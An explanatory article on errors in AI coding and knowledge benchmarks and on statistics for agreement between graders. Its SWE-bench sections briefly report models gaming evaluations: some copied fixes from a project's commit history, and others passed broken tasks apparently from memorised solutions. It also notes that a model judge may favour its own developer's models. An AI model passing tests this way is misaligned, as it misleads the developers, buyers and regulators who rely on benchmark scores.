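SWE-bench, released in 2023, was built from real issues that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. It reused the tests that came with each fix, but some of those tests rejected correct repairs. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had three software experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, and it kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, still estimated that 5–10% of the 500 had errors. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed".

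OpenAI found more errors than that when it reviewed SWE-bench Verified again. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 59.4% of the problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the problem description didn't mention. In 18.8%, they tested functions that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

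One of these problems comes from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code. The issue was a request for pylint's diagrams to show the types programmers had declared for their variables. The human fix happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, so a solution that gives the function a different name fails before any test runs. Another problem comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The problem description covers one missing solution to a type of equation, but the tests belong to a change that fixed three separate issues. Models often made the requested repair but failed because of the other two issues.

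The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, so it overstates the share of bad problems in the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the problems. If all 82 were impossible, no model could honestly score above 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, and this slowdown may have been largely due to the tests.

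Broken tasks become more of a problem as models improve. Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible. When the best model scores 50%, these tasks account for a fifth of its failures, but when it scores 85%, they account for two thirds. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect among difficult tasks collected from many existing benchmarks. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In four of the tasks, the adapted software never triggered the events that the scoring program was waiting for, so every attempt ran out of time.

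### Passes on broken tasks

A model that has seen a benchmark's solutions can pass even an unfair test. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the problem description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1, which was correct.

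OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they remembered. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identifier. A model that remembers the original fix is therefore more likely to pass the tests for these problems than an equally able one that doesn't. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

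Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The audit appeared after mid-June 2026, by which time Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

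An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and OpenAI had them reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and searched each project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

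- Overly strict tests insist on details that the prompt doesn't mention, as with pylint's function name.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a programmer could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests barely check the requested feature, so incomplete work passes.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour. In a task from the OpenLibrary project, the prompt called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

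Only low-coverage tests tend to produce false passes. The other three faults mostly make good work fail, which would lower scores. Even so, the model must have passed some broken tasks, because it scored 80.3% and so failed only 19.7% of the benchmark. Even if every task it failed was broken, the broken tasks it passed make up 27.4 − 19.7 = 7.7% of the benchmark, or about 56 tasks. On the engineers' count, the minimum is 34.1 − 19.7 = 14.4%, or about 105 tasks.

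Loose tests can explain part of this. The agent-assisted review listed low test coverage as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers listed it in 9.4%. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, 3.6 points would still have to come from tasks with a different main fault, or 5.0 points by the engineers' count. Some of these tasks may also have had loose tests, since the engineers often chose several labels. A model might also guess an unstated requirement by following the project's conventions. Otherwise, it must have already known the solution or found it somewhere.

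The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped a coding benchmark because some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history, the record of every change to its code. A copied fix can pass the same tests as an original one. NIST warns that scoring has to resist this kind of gaming, especially when agents can run code or use the internet. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes all history after the original issue and blocks network access so that models can't look up the answer, although they may still have memorized it.

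The audit does not show whether 80.3% was too high or too low. A model with that score solved about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, the model could have solved anywhere from 387 to all 531 of the sound ones, a score of 73% to 100%. Someone with the task-by-task results could settle this in minutes by rescoring the model without the broken tasks.

### Judging the tests

Deciding that a test is broken takes judgment, so an audit of a checked result is also a graded result. The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro used the same 286 tasks and the same definitions, but their counts differed by 49. The engineers' labels overlapped with the kinds of fault flagged in the agent-assisted review in 74% of cases. The reviews were also not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view.

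The way auditors choose tasks also affects which faults they find. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI started from problems that a model often failed. This helps find tests that reject correct repairs but is likely to miss tests that accept bad ones, because a bad repair that passes is counted as a success.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* was posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. It started from 100 randomly chosen tasks and, with help from Claude, found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. Another task, from a project called flipt, required a wrong solution. The operator "is not one of" should return true when a value is missing from a list, but the tests expected false because they were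 copied from a version of the project that still contained the bug.

A commenter on the post reported a separate audit of the entire set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. That is lower than either of OpenAI's figures, but it doesn't count tasks that are too easy to pass. By any of these audits, the benchmark has far too many faulty tasks to separate models whose scores differ by a few points.

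### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

An answer key can be harder to audit than a set of tests, because the auditor may have to solve the problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. Few people can check answers that difficult outside their own specialty.

The organisers tried to clean up the benchmark by offering rewards to people who reported mistakes. In April 2025 they removed the confirmed errors and the questions that a web search could easily answer. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes the final set of 2,500 questions. *Nature* published the benchmark's paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, at the end of January 2026.

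A month later, a team at Alibaba released a much less favourable audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists judged every question and its stored answer, and several AI models attempted each question eight times for comparison. Internal experts then made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143, and marked the other 689 as uncertain, either because experts disagreed or because nobody available had the necessary knowledge.

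One of the wrong answers concerned speculative decoding, a method of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes the next word, and the target model accepts it with probability

r = min(1, P_target / P_draft),

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give to that word. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The key had "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips introduce tiny rounding differences. A model that understood the method would have lost the mark.

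The 73% includes corrections that affected only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring, so fewer than 73% of the benchmark's answers were bad. The models' scores give a better estimate of how many questions had changes to their wording or stored answer. On those questions, GPT-5.2 went from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38.0 points. Over the full set it gained 9.95 points. Apart from chance variation, its score could change only on the altered questions, so they must make up about 9.95 ÷ 38.0, or 26%, of the set. Gemini 3 Pro's gains of 29.9 and 7.8 points give the same estimate.

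Correcting the questions changed the scores much more than the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and stayed first, and Grok 4.1 rose from 19.9% to 29.0% and stayed last. None of the seven models overtook another, although two that had tied moved slightly apart. A buyer looking for the best model would have chosen the same one using the faulty key, but a regulator whose rule covered models scoring above 45% would have missed both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

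The size of the correction is less certain than its direction. Zhai and colleagues used the models' answers as part of the evidence that an answer key was wrong, so any mistaken correction probably moved the key towards the answers models tend to give. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, which were among those tested, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking's gain of 8.2 points was typical, so there is no sign that the audit favoured it.

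The same estimate affects how current scores should be read. If a quarter of the stored answers or questions needed correcting, a model that was right every time might score as little as 74% against the original key, or even less if some of the uncertain questions also contain errors. Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% could therefore be close to the highest score a model can get from knowledge alone. Some of that score could also come from memorising wrong answers in the original key.

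The organisers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among the firm's current tests and has moved the original exam to the legacy section. The firm's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) reports 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond. That figure can't be compared with Fable's 74.2%, because the questions differ and Fable had tools. Even with a perfect answer key, either score would still include the model judge's mistakes.

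### Code that passes but would not be merged

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept AI-written code changes that pass the tests. It asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they would in their normal work, without telling them where each change came from. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The main comparison used only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected.

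METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

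Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests should not have passed them. Others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Those rejections don't show errors in the tests, which were never meant to measure style. The 24.2-point gap therefore reflects both test errors and merge standards that the tests don't cover, and better tests would close only part of it.

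The gap also affected estimates of time horizon, another common measure of ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes using the tests and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks take people similar amounts of time.

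The human baseline of 68% also needs careful interpretation. The maintainers judged the average human change to be about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of their rejections were probably over small points. With only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 55% and 81%, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The results may also depend on how strict each maintainer was. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, which had two reviewers, and 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, which had one each. The pytest figure may reflect an unusually demanding maintainer as much as the project itself.

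Another weak point is METR's assumption that a change that failed the tests would also have failed review. METR checked this on 27 issues and found one where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. OpenAI's reviewers, however, had found flawed tests or descriptions in at least 82 of the 500 problems. Both findings can be true because a flawed test doesn't reject every acceptable change. But METR's 27 issues were not a random sample, and if the tests wrongly rejected more changes than METR assumed, the true gap is smaller.

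METR lists other limits. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the 24.2 points can't be applied to current systems. The models had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise a change after comments. METR expects better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. Reviewers worked without the automated checks that normally run alongside a review. They may have recognised some of the human fixes, or guessed from the style that a change was AI-written.

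Other choices favoured the models. METR asked the reviewers to overlook missing tests that a project would normally require. The human fixes averaged about 17 changed lines, and larger changes give a maintainer more to object to. The size of the gap for today's models is unknown, but a test score alone is still poor evidence that a project would accept a model's work.

### FrontierCode

The coding company Cognition built the FrontierCode benchmark to try to close this gap by scoring what maintainers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers listed what a change would need before they would merge it, and the benchmark uses several methods to check these criteria.

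| What the benchmark examines | How it does so | What gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the change solves the problem | Runs hidden tests | Software |
| The same, when many solutions are possible | A model adapts the tests or code so that they fit together, then software runs them | A model and software |
| Whether the project still builds and meets its style rules | Runs the project's own commands | Software |
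| Whether the submitted tests are useful | Runs them on the unrepaired code, where they should fail | Software |
| Whether the change stays within its scope | Limits the files and lines it may touch, and sometimes the kind of edit | Software, sometimes a model |
| Whether the code is well written | Compares the change with a written criterion | A model |

Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. The others add to the score according to their weight.

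These criteria can detect problems that ordinary tests miss. One task asks for a single function, `LOG_WARNING`, to handle every warning that a C++ program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly, so a test of its output would pass. But if someone later changes where warnings go, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution failed.

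Adapting the tests to the submission deals with the pylint problem, since a correct solution no longer fails because of a function's name. But the model that adapts the tests could change more than names and remove a requirement that a bad solution would have failed. Authors try to catch such errors by submitting deliberately bad solutions, which should fail, and valid but unusual ones, which should pass.

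Cognition says these precautions cut errors by 81%, but it describes that figure in two ways. In the introduction to the post, it claims an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-bench Pro. Later it claims 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", counting both false passes and false fails. Suppose SWE-bench Pro passed 10 bad solutions and failed 20 good ones in every 100. Under the first description, FrontierCode would pass about 2 bad solutions and could fail any number of good ones. Under the second, it would make about 6 errors in total.

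On either reading, someone had to decide which verdicts were errors. Lu and colleagues refer to an analysis of agents' runs but don't say who judged the runs or whether the judges knew which benchmark each came from. Cognition has an interest in the result because it created the benchmark and sells a coding agent, Devin. The figure is best read as Cognition's own estimate that its benchmark makes fewer mistakes.

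Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, raised the standard. It draws on 55% more projects, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the prompt mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. Weaker models lost far more, with Kimi K3 falling from 44.2% to 17.7%. The models had not changed, so anyone who quotes a FrontierCode score needs to give the version. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 49.1% on version 2.0.

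The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A change that clears every blocker but misses some lesser criteria earns only part of a point, so the share that clears every blocker is at least 49.1% and probably higher. No maintainer reviews the changes, and the score depends partly on whether a model applies the criteria as their author intended.

Lu and colleagues write that any change that meets the criteria "would actually be approved". METR's study gives some reason to doubt this, since the maintainers in it rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged. Cognition could test the claim by asking maintainers who did not help write the criteria to review a mix of passing and failing changes without seeing the scores. If they accepted most of the passing changes and few of the failing ones, FrontierCode would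 be much better evidence of useful work than a set of unit tests.

Even the reference solutions now involve more judgment. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition made many of these edits because its reviewers had found subtle faults in the originals, including a security hole that it reported to the maintainers. The new references are probably better code, but they depend on the opinion of Cognition's reviewers rather than on a merged change that an outsider can look up.

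Outsiders can't easily check that opinion, because Cognition keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its scores from Cognition and labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Because SWE-bench Pro has public tasks, an outsider was able to find serious faults in them within a day of OpenAI's recommendation, but models also had a chance to learn the answers.

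## What agreement between graders measures

Evaluators usually test a graded result by giving the same outputs to two or more graders, who work separately, and reporting how closely their verdicts match. Several statistics measure this agreement, and the same verdicts can look excellent on one and very poor on another.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose graders A and B each mark 100 outputs, with these invented results:

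| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A fails | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 45 = 90 outputs, so percent agreement is 90%. But they would agree on about half the outputs even if each of them tossed a coin. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes this chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

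where p_o is the share of outputs on which the graders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. To find p_e, multiply the two pass rates together, do the same with the two fail rates, and add the results. Here that gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so κ = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80. In other words, A and B achieved 80% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A negative kappa means that graders agreed less often than chance would predict.

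Kappa doesn't show whether one grader is more lenient. If all ten disagreements were outputs that A passed and B failed, A's pass rate would be 55% and B's 45%, but kappa would still be 0.80. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, therefore recommend publishing the full two-by-two table. They also show that five other common statistics, including the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, give the same number on pass-or-fail verdicts, so reporting several of them adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

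### When almost everything fails

On a hard benchmark, most outputs fail. In the next table, the pass rate falls while the graders still disagree on ten of every 100 outputs, five in each direction. The last column shows AC1, an alternative to kappa.

| Each grader's pass rate | Both pass | Both fail | Percent agreement | Chance agreement (kappa) | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
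| 20% | 15 | 75 | 90% | 68% | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 5 | 85 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0 | 90 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

Kappa drops sharply when two graders fail nearly everything, because they would then agree most of the time by chance, and kappa discounts chance agreement. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the low value still reflects a real disagreement. The graders agree that the system usually fails, but not on which outputs succeed. In the bottom row, each grader passed five outputs, with no overlap.

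The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid the collapse. In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, he objects that kappa calculates chance agreement as if the two graders' verdicts were unrelated on every output. In his view graders guess only on hard cases, so only those cases can produce agreement by chance. AC1 has the same formula as kappa but a different chance term, which for pass-or-fail verdicts is

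p_e = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average pass rate. Gwet estimates the share of guessed verdicts as 4π(1 − π), which is highest when passes and fails are evenly split, and assumes that guesses match half the time. At a 5% pass rate this gives 19% guesses and 9.5% chance agreement, so AC1 is 0.89.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 on the basis of a real case. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 48 trials (84%), but kappa was only 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues consider the AC1 figure more plausible. However, their totals also imply that the evaluators agreed very little about which trials had randomised communities. At least one evaluator chose "community" for nine trials, but only one of those trials got that label from a second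 evaluator, and none got it from all three. The low kappa would therefore have been more useful than the high AC1 to anyone who needed to find the community trials.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, make a more basic criticism. AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two independent graders with the same pass rate π would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which Vach and Gerke find counterintuitive. In their example, two graders each pass 90% of items and disagree as often as those pass rates allow, which gives a kappa of −0.11 but an AC1 of 0.76. Similarly, two graders who each passed a random 5% of outputs without reading them would get a kappa of about zero but an AC1 of about 0.90.

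A high AC1 on a hard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that graders can recognise a success. Comparing the number of outputs that both graders passed with the number that only one passed is a more direct check than either coefficient.

### More graders and finer scales

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, even if some of them skip some items. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

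α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For the graders above with a 10% pass rate, D_o is 0.10 and D_e is about 0.18, so alpha is about 0.44, almost the same as kappa.

On an ordered scale, alpha can also weight disagreements by size. Ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5. With squared distances, alpha counts the first disagreement as 1 and the second as 16. Weighted kappa does the same for two graders.

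The choice of statistic can change the result a great deal, and a vendor could truthfully quote any of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of legal search results on a four-point scale with GPT-4o's ratings. Exact agreement was 56% and kappa was 0.35, but alpha was 0.70 and one version of AC2, which extends AC1 to ordered scales, was 0.78.

For numerical scores, such as marks out of 100, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs:

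ICC = V_outputs / (V_outputs + V_graders + V_residual),

where V_graders is the variation due to some graders being more generous than others, and V_residual is everything left over.

Suppose one grader gives five reports 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, and another gives them 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The graders never agree on a score, but they rank the reports identically. The intraclass correlation is 0.83 by the formula above, and 1 by another version that leaves out V_graders. The second version is enough for a buyer who only wants to pick the best report. A regulator with a pass mark of 7 needs the first, because one grader would pass three reports and the other would pass four.

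Test-retest consistency measures how closely a grader's verdicts match the same grader's earlier verdicts on the same items. Evaluators can calculate it with any of the statistics above. A person may remember the first verdict, so the second session should come some time later. A model judge can repeat the test hundreds of times at little cost. Turning down its randomness makes its verdicts more consistent, including the mistaken ones.

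| Kind of verdict | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, or unordered categories, from two graders | Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa, with the full table |
| The same from several graders, or with some verdicts missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered levels, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa, or alpha with distances |
| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation |
| The same grader at two different times | Test-retest consistency, using whichever measure suits the scale |

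Graders sometimes decline to give a verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch describe three ways to handle this: leave those items out, count them as fails, or treat "cannot assess" as a third verdict. Leaving the items out usually makes agreement look better, because graders tend to decline the hard cases. An agreement figure should therefore come with the share of items it covers.

### Graders who agree and are wrong

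High agreement between graders shows that a grading procedure is reliable, but not that its verdicts are valid. Suppose two graders mark 100 legal memos without looking up the cases they cite. Both pass the same 80 well-written memos and fail the other 20, so kappa is 1. If 30 of the 80 cite cases that don't exist, both graders wrongly passed those 30, and the pass rate should have been 50% instead of 80%.

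If a third person graded the memos by looking up the cases and got every verdict right, she would agree with each of the other two graders on 70% of the memos, with a kappa of only 0.40. An evaluator who chose graders for their agreement with one another would drop her, even though she is the only accurate one.

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in text analysis, Krippendorff distinguishes three properties that people often call reliability. Stability means that a grader gives the same verdicts again, replicability means that different graders reach the same verdicts from the same instructions, and accuracy means that the verdicts match a trusted standard. He considers replicability stronger evidence than stability and weaker evidence than accuracy, but recommends measuring it in most cases because a trusted standard is rarely available.

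Krippendorff warns that agreement overstates even replicability when graders discuss the instructions, settle doubtful cases by consensus, or receive undocumented training. New graders with only the written instructions would probably agree less. To find out whether a rubric works, an auditor should therefore give it to people who had no part in writing it.

### Averaging several graders

Adding graders reduces errors that differ from one grader to the next. Suppose three graders each give the wrong verdict on 20% of outputs, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two graders are, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. If all three are wrong on the same outputs, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

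The same is true of numerical scores. If every grader is on average b points too generous and also makes an independent random error with standard deviation s, the typical error of an average over n graders is

√(b² + s²/n).

With b = 5 and s = 10, the typical error is 11.2 points for one grader, 7.1 for four and 5.1 for a hundred. The error never falls below five points, however many graders the evaluator hires. But the graders' average becomes more stable as graders are added, so a report based on a hundred graders could give a margin of error of about two points for a score that is five points too high.

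Averaging also improves the reliability figure itself. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the effect of making a test longer, and it works for adding graders too:

ρ_K = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the reliability of one grader and ρ_K that of the average of K graders. If ρ is 0.5, the average of nine graders has a reliability of 0.9. Both figures are correct, but a company that tests with nine graders and then uses one in production should quote the lower one.

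Some shared biases are easy to detect. A model judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter recommends swapping the order, because a judge with this bias will then pick the other answer. Showing the answers in random order and averaging the verdicts turns the bias into random error, which more comparisons can reduce. A shared preference for long answers is harder to remove, because changing the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

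### The customary cut-offs

Reports often describe a kappa above 0.60 as "substantial" agreement. The label comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect.

Landis and Koch described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them to help discuss one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how certain they were that each had multiple sclerosis. The neurologists gave the same classification to only 64 of 149 patients in Winnipeg, but the resulting kappa of about 0.21 still counts as "fair".

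The thresholds of 0.667 and 0.8 come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace 0.8 to Krippendorff's 1980 observation that correlations between two coded variables tended not to be statistically significant when reliability was below 0.8. Computational linguists then adopted the threshold for kappa and for quite different uses of data. ATLAS.ti's software manual, *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, gives Krippendorff's later advice to reject data with an alpha below 0.667 and generally to accept 0.8. The manual recommends a stricter limit if the result could endanger someone's life.

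Reidsma and Carletta tested the 0.8 rule with simulated data. They added errors to 3,000 correctly labelled examples, trained a neural network on part of the data, and compared its score on the faulty labels with its score on the correct ones. When the errors were random, the network scored higher on the correct labels, even at low kappa. When the simulated graders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappa its score on the faulty labels was too high. As kappa fell, this inflation began at about 0.55 in some simulations and above 0.8 in others. They concluded that no single threshold could work. Their experiment was about training data, but benchmark scores also depend on whether errors are random or systematic.

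The thresholds also allow less disagreement on benchmarks where most outputs pass or most fail. An alpha of 0.8 allows graders to disagree on about 10% of outputs when half of them pass, but on less than 2% when only 5% pass.

For these reasons, none of the cut-offs can be used to work out how much to take off a score. In the first example above, kappa was 0.80. If B was right every time, A's five false passes and five false fails cancel out, and A's score of 50% needs no correction. In the legal memo example, two graders had a kappa of 1, but their score was 30 points too high. A rule that took more off a score when agreement was lower would cut the accurate score and leave the inflated one unchanged. The size of a correction depends on the rates of false passes and false fails, and neither rate can be calculated from agreement between graders.

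## How far human experts agree when they grade AI work

Human experts usually make the final judgment on AI work that software can't score. Their judgments determine the results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two benchmarks of paid work, and developers judge automated graders by how closely they match the experts. But experts often disagree with one another, and in one study they missed many factual errors in their own fields.

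### Office work in GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval with professionals from 44 occupations, who based its tasks on their own work in fields such as law, nursing and journalism. Each task requires a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and often comes with reference files. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

For the public tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from the relevant occupation compared AI work with human work. Graders read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

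Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. OpenAI also trained an automated grader based on GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Neither figure is ordinary percent agreement. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts H₁ and H₂ is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. A grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

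Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct for chance because they considered kappa and similar statistics less directly applicable to ordered scores. But weighted kappa suits ordered scores, and the formula above already gives its observed agreement. If experts preferred the AI's work half the time and never called a tie, chance agreement would be 50%. Weighted kappa would then be (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.42, for two experts and 0.31 for the automated grader and an expert. The five-point gap would be a quarter of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

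Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak work is easier to distinguish from a professional's and seldom wins. Graders would also agree more often by chance about weak models. Leaving ties aside, chance agreement would be about 78% for GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, but only 52% for GPT-5, which won 39%. High agreement about a weak model is therefore a poor guide to how well graders would agree about a strong one.

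The automated grader agreed with experts less often on outputs from OpenAI's own strong models, and it came closest to the level of human agreement on other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. That explanation is plausible, and comparing the win rates that experts and the automated grader gave each company's models would test it. The 65.7% agreement rate excludes 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, such as those that required internet access. OpenAI still recommends expert grading.

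In a follow-up, other experts reviewed a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They judged GPT-5's work better than the human's in 23% of their ratings, usable but weaker in about half, and bad or worse in roughly 29%. Reviewers may have been reluctant to overturn a verdict because the wording of that option mentioned that the first grader had decided otherwise.

The follow-up covered only losses, so it could only have raised GPT-5's score. With a 39% win rate, reversing 23% of the losses would add 14 points. Also reversing 23% of the wins would subtract 9 points, leaving a net gain of 5.

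The comparisons were also not fully blind. OpenAI removed model names from the files, but its own models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders who recognised AI work and shared a prejudice against it would have agreed more often but judged less fairly.

### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 freelance projects for the Remote Labor Index, including product designs, animated videos and architectural plans. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025).

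Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement on these pass-or-fail verdicts, but the best agent's work passed on only six of the 240 projects (2.5%) in their study. When passes are this rare, a grader who rejected every project without looking at it would still agree 97% of the time with a grader who passed 3%.

The paper doesn't define the 94.4%, but it probably refers to pairs of graders, because the paper gives chance agreement as 33% for a separate test with three possible verdicts. That is right for two graders choosing at random, while three would all agree only 11% of the time. But Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, describes the 94.4% as "achieved using a majority vote". The table gives kappa for both possible meanings. Its pass rates are assumptions, because the paper doesn't report how often single graders passed a deliverable.

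| Assumed pass rate of a single grader | Kappa if pairs of graders agreed 94.4% of the time | Kappa if all three graders agreed 94.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.61 |

The 94.4% is therefore compatible with anything from almost no agreement beyond chance to fairly good agreement.

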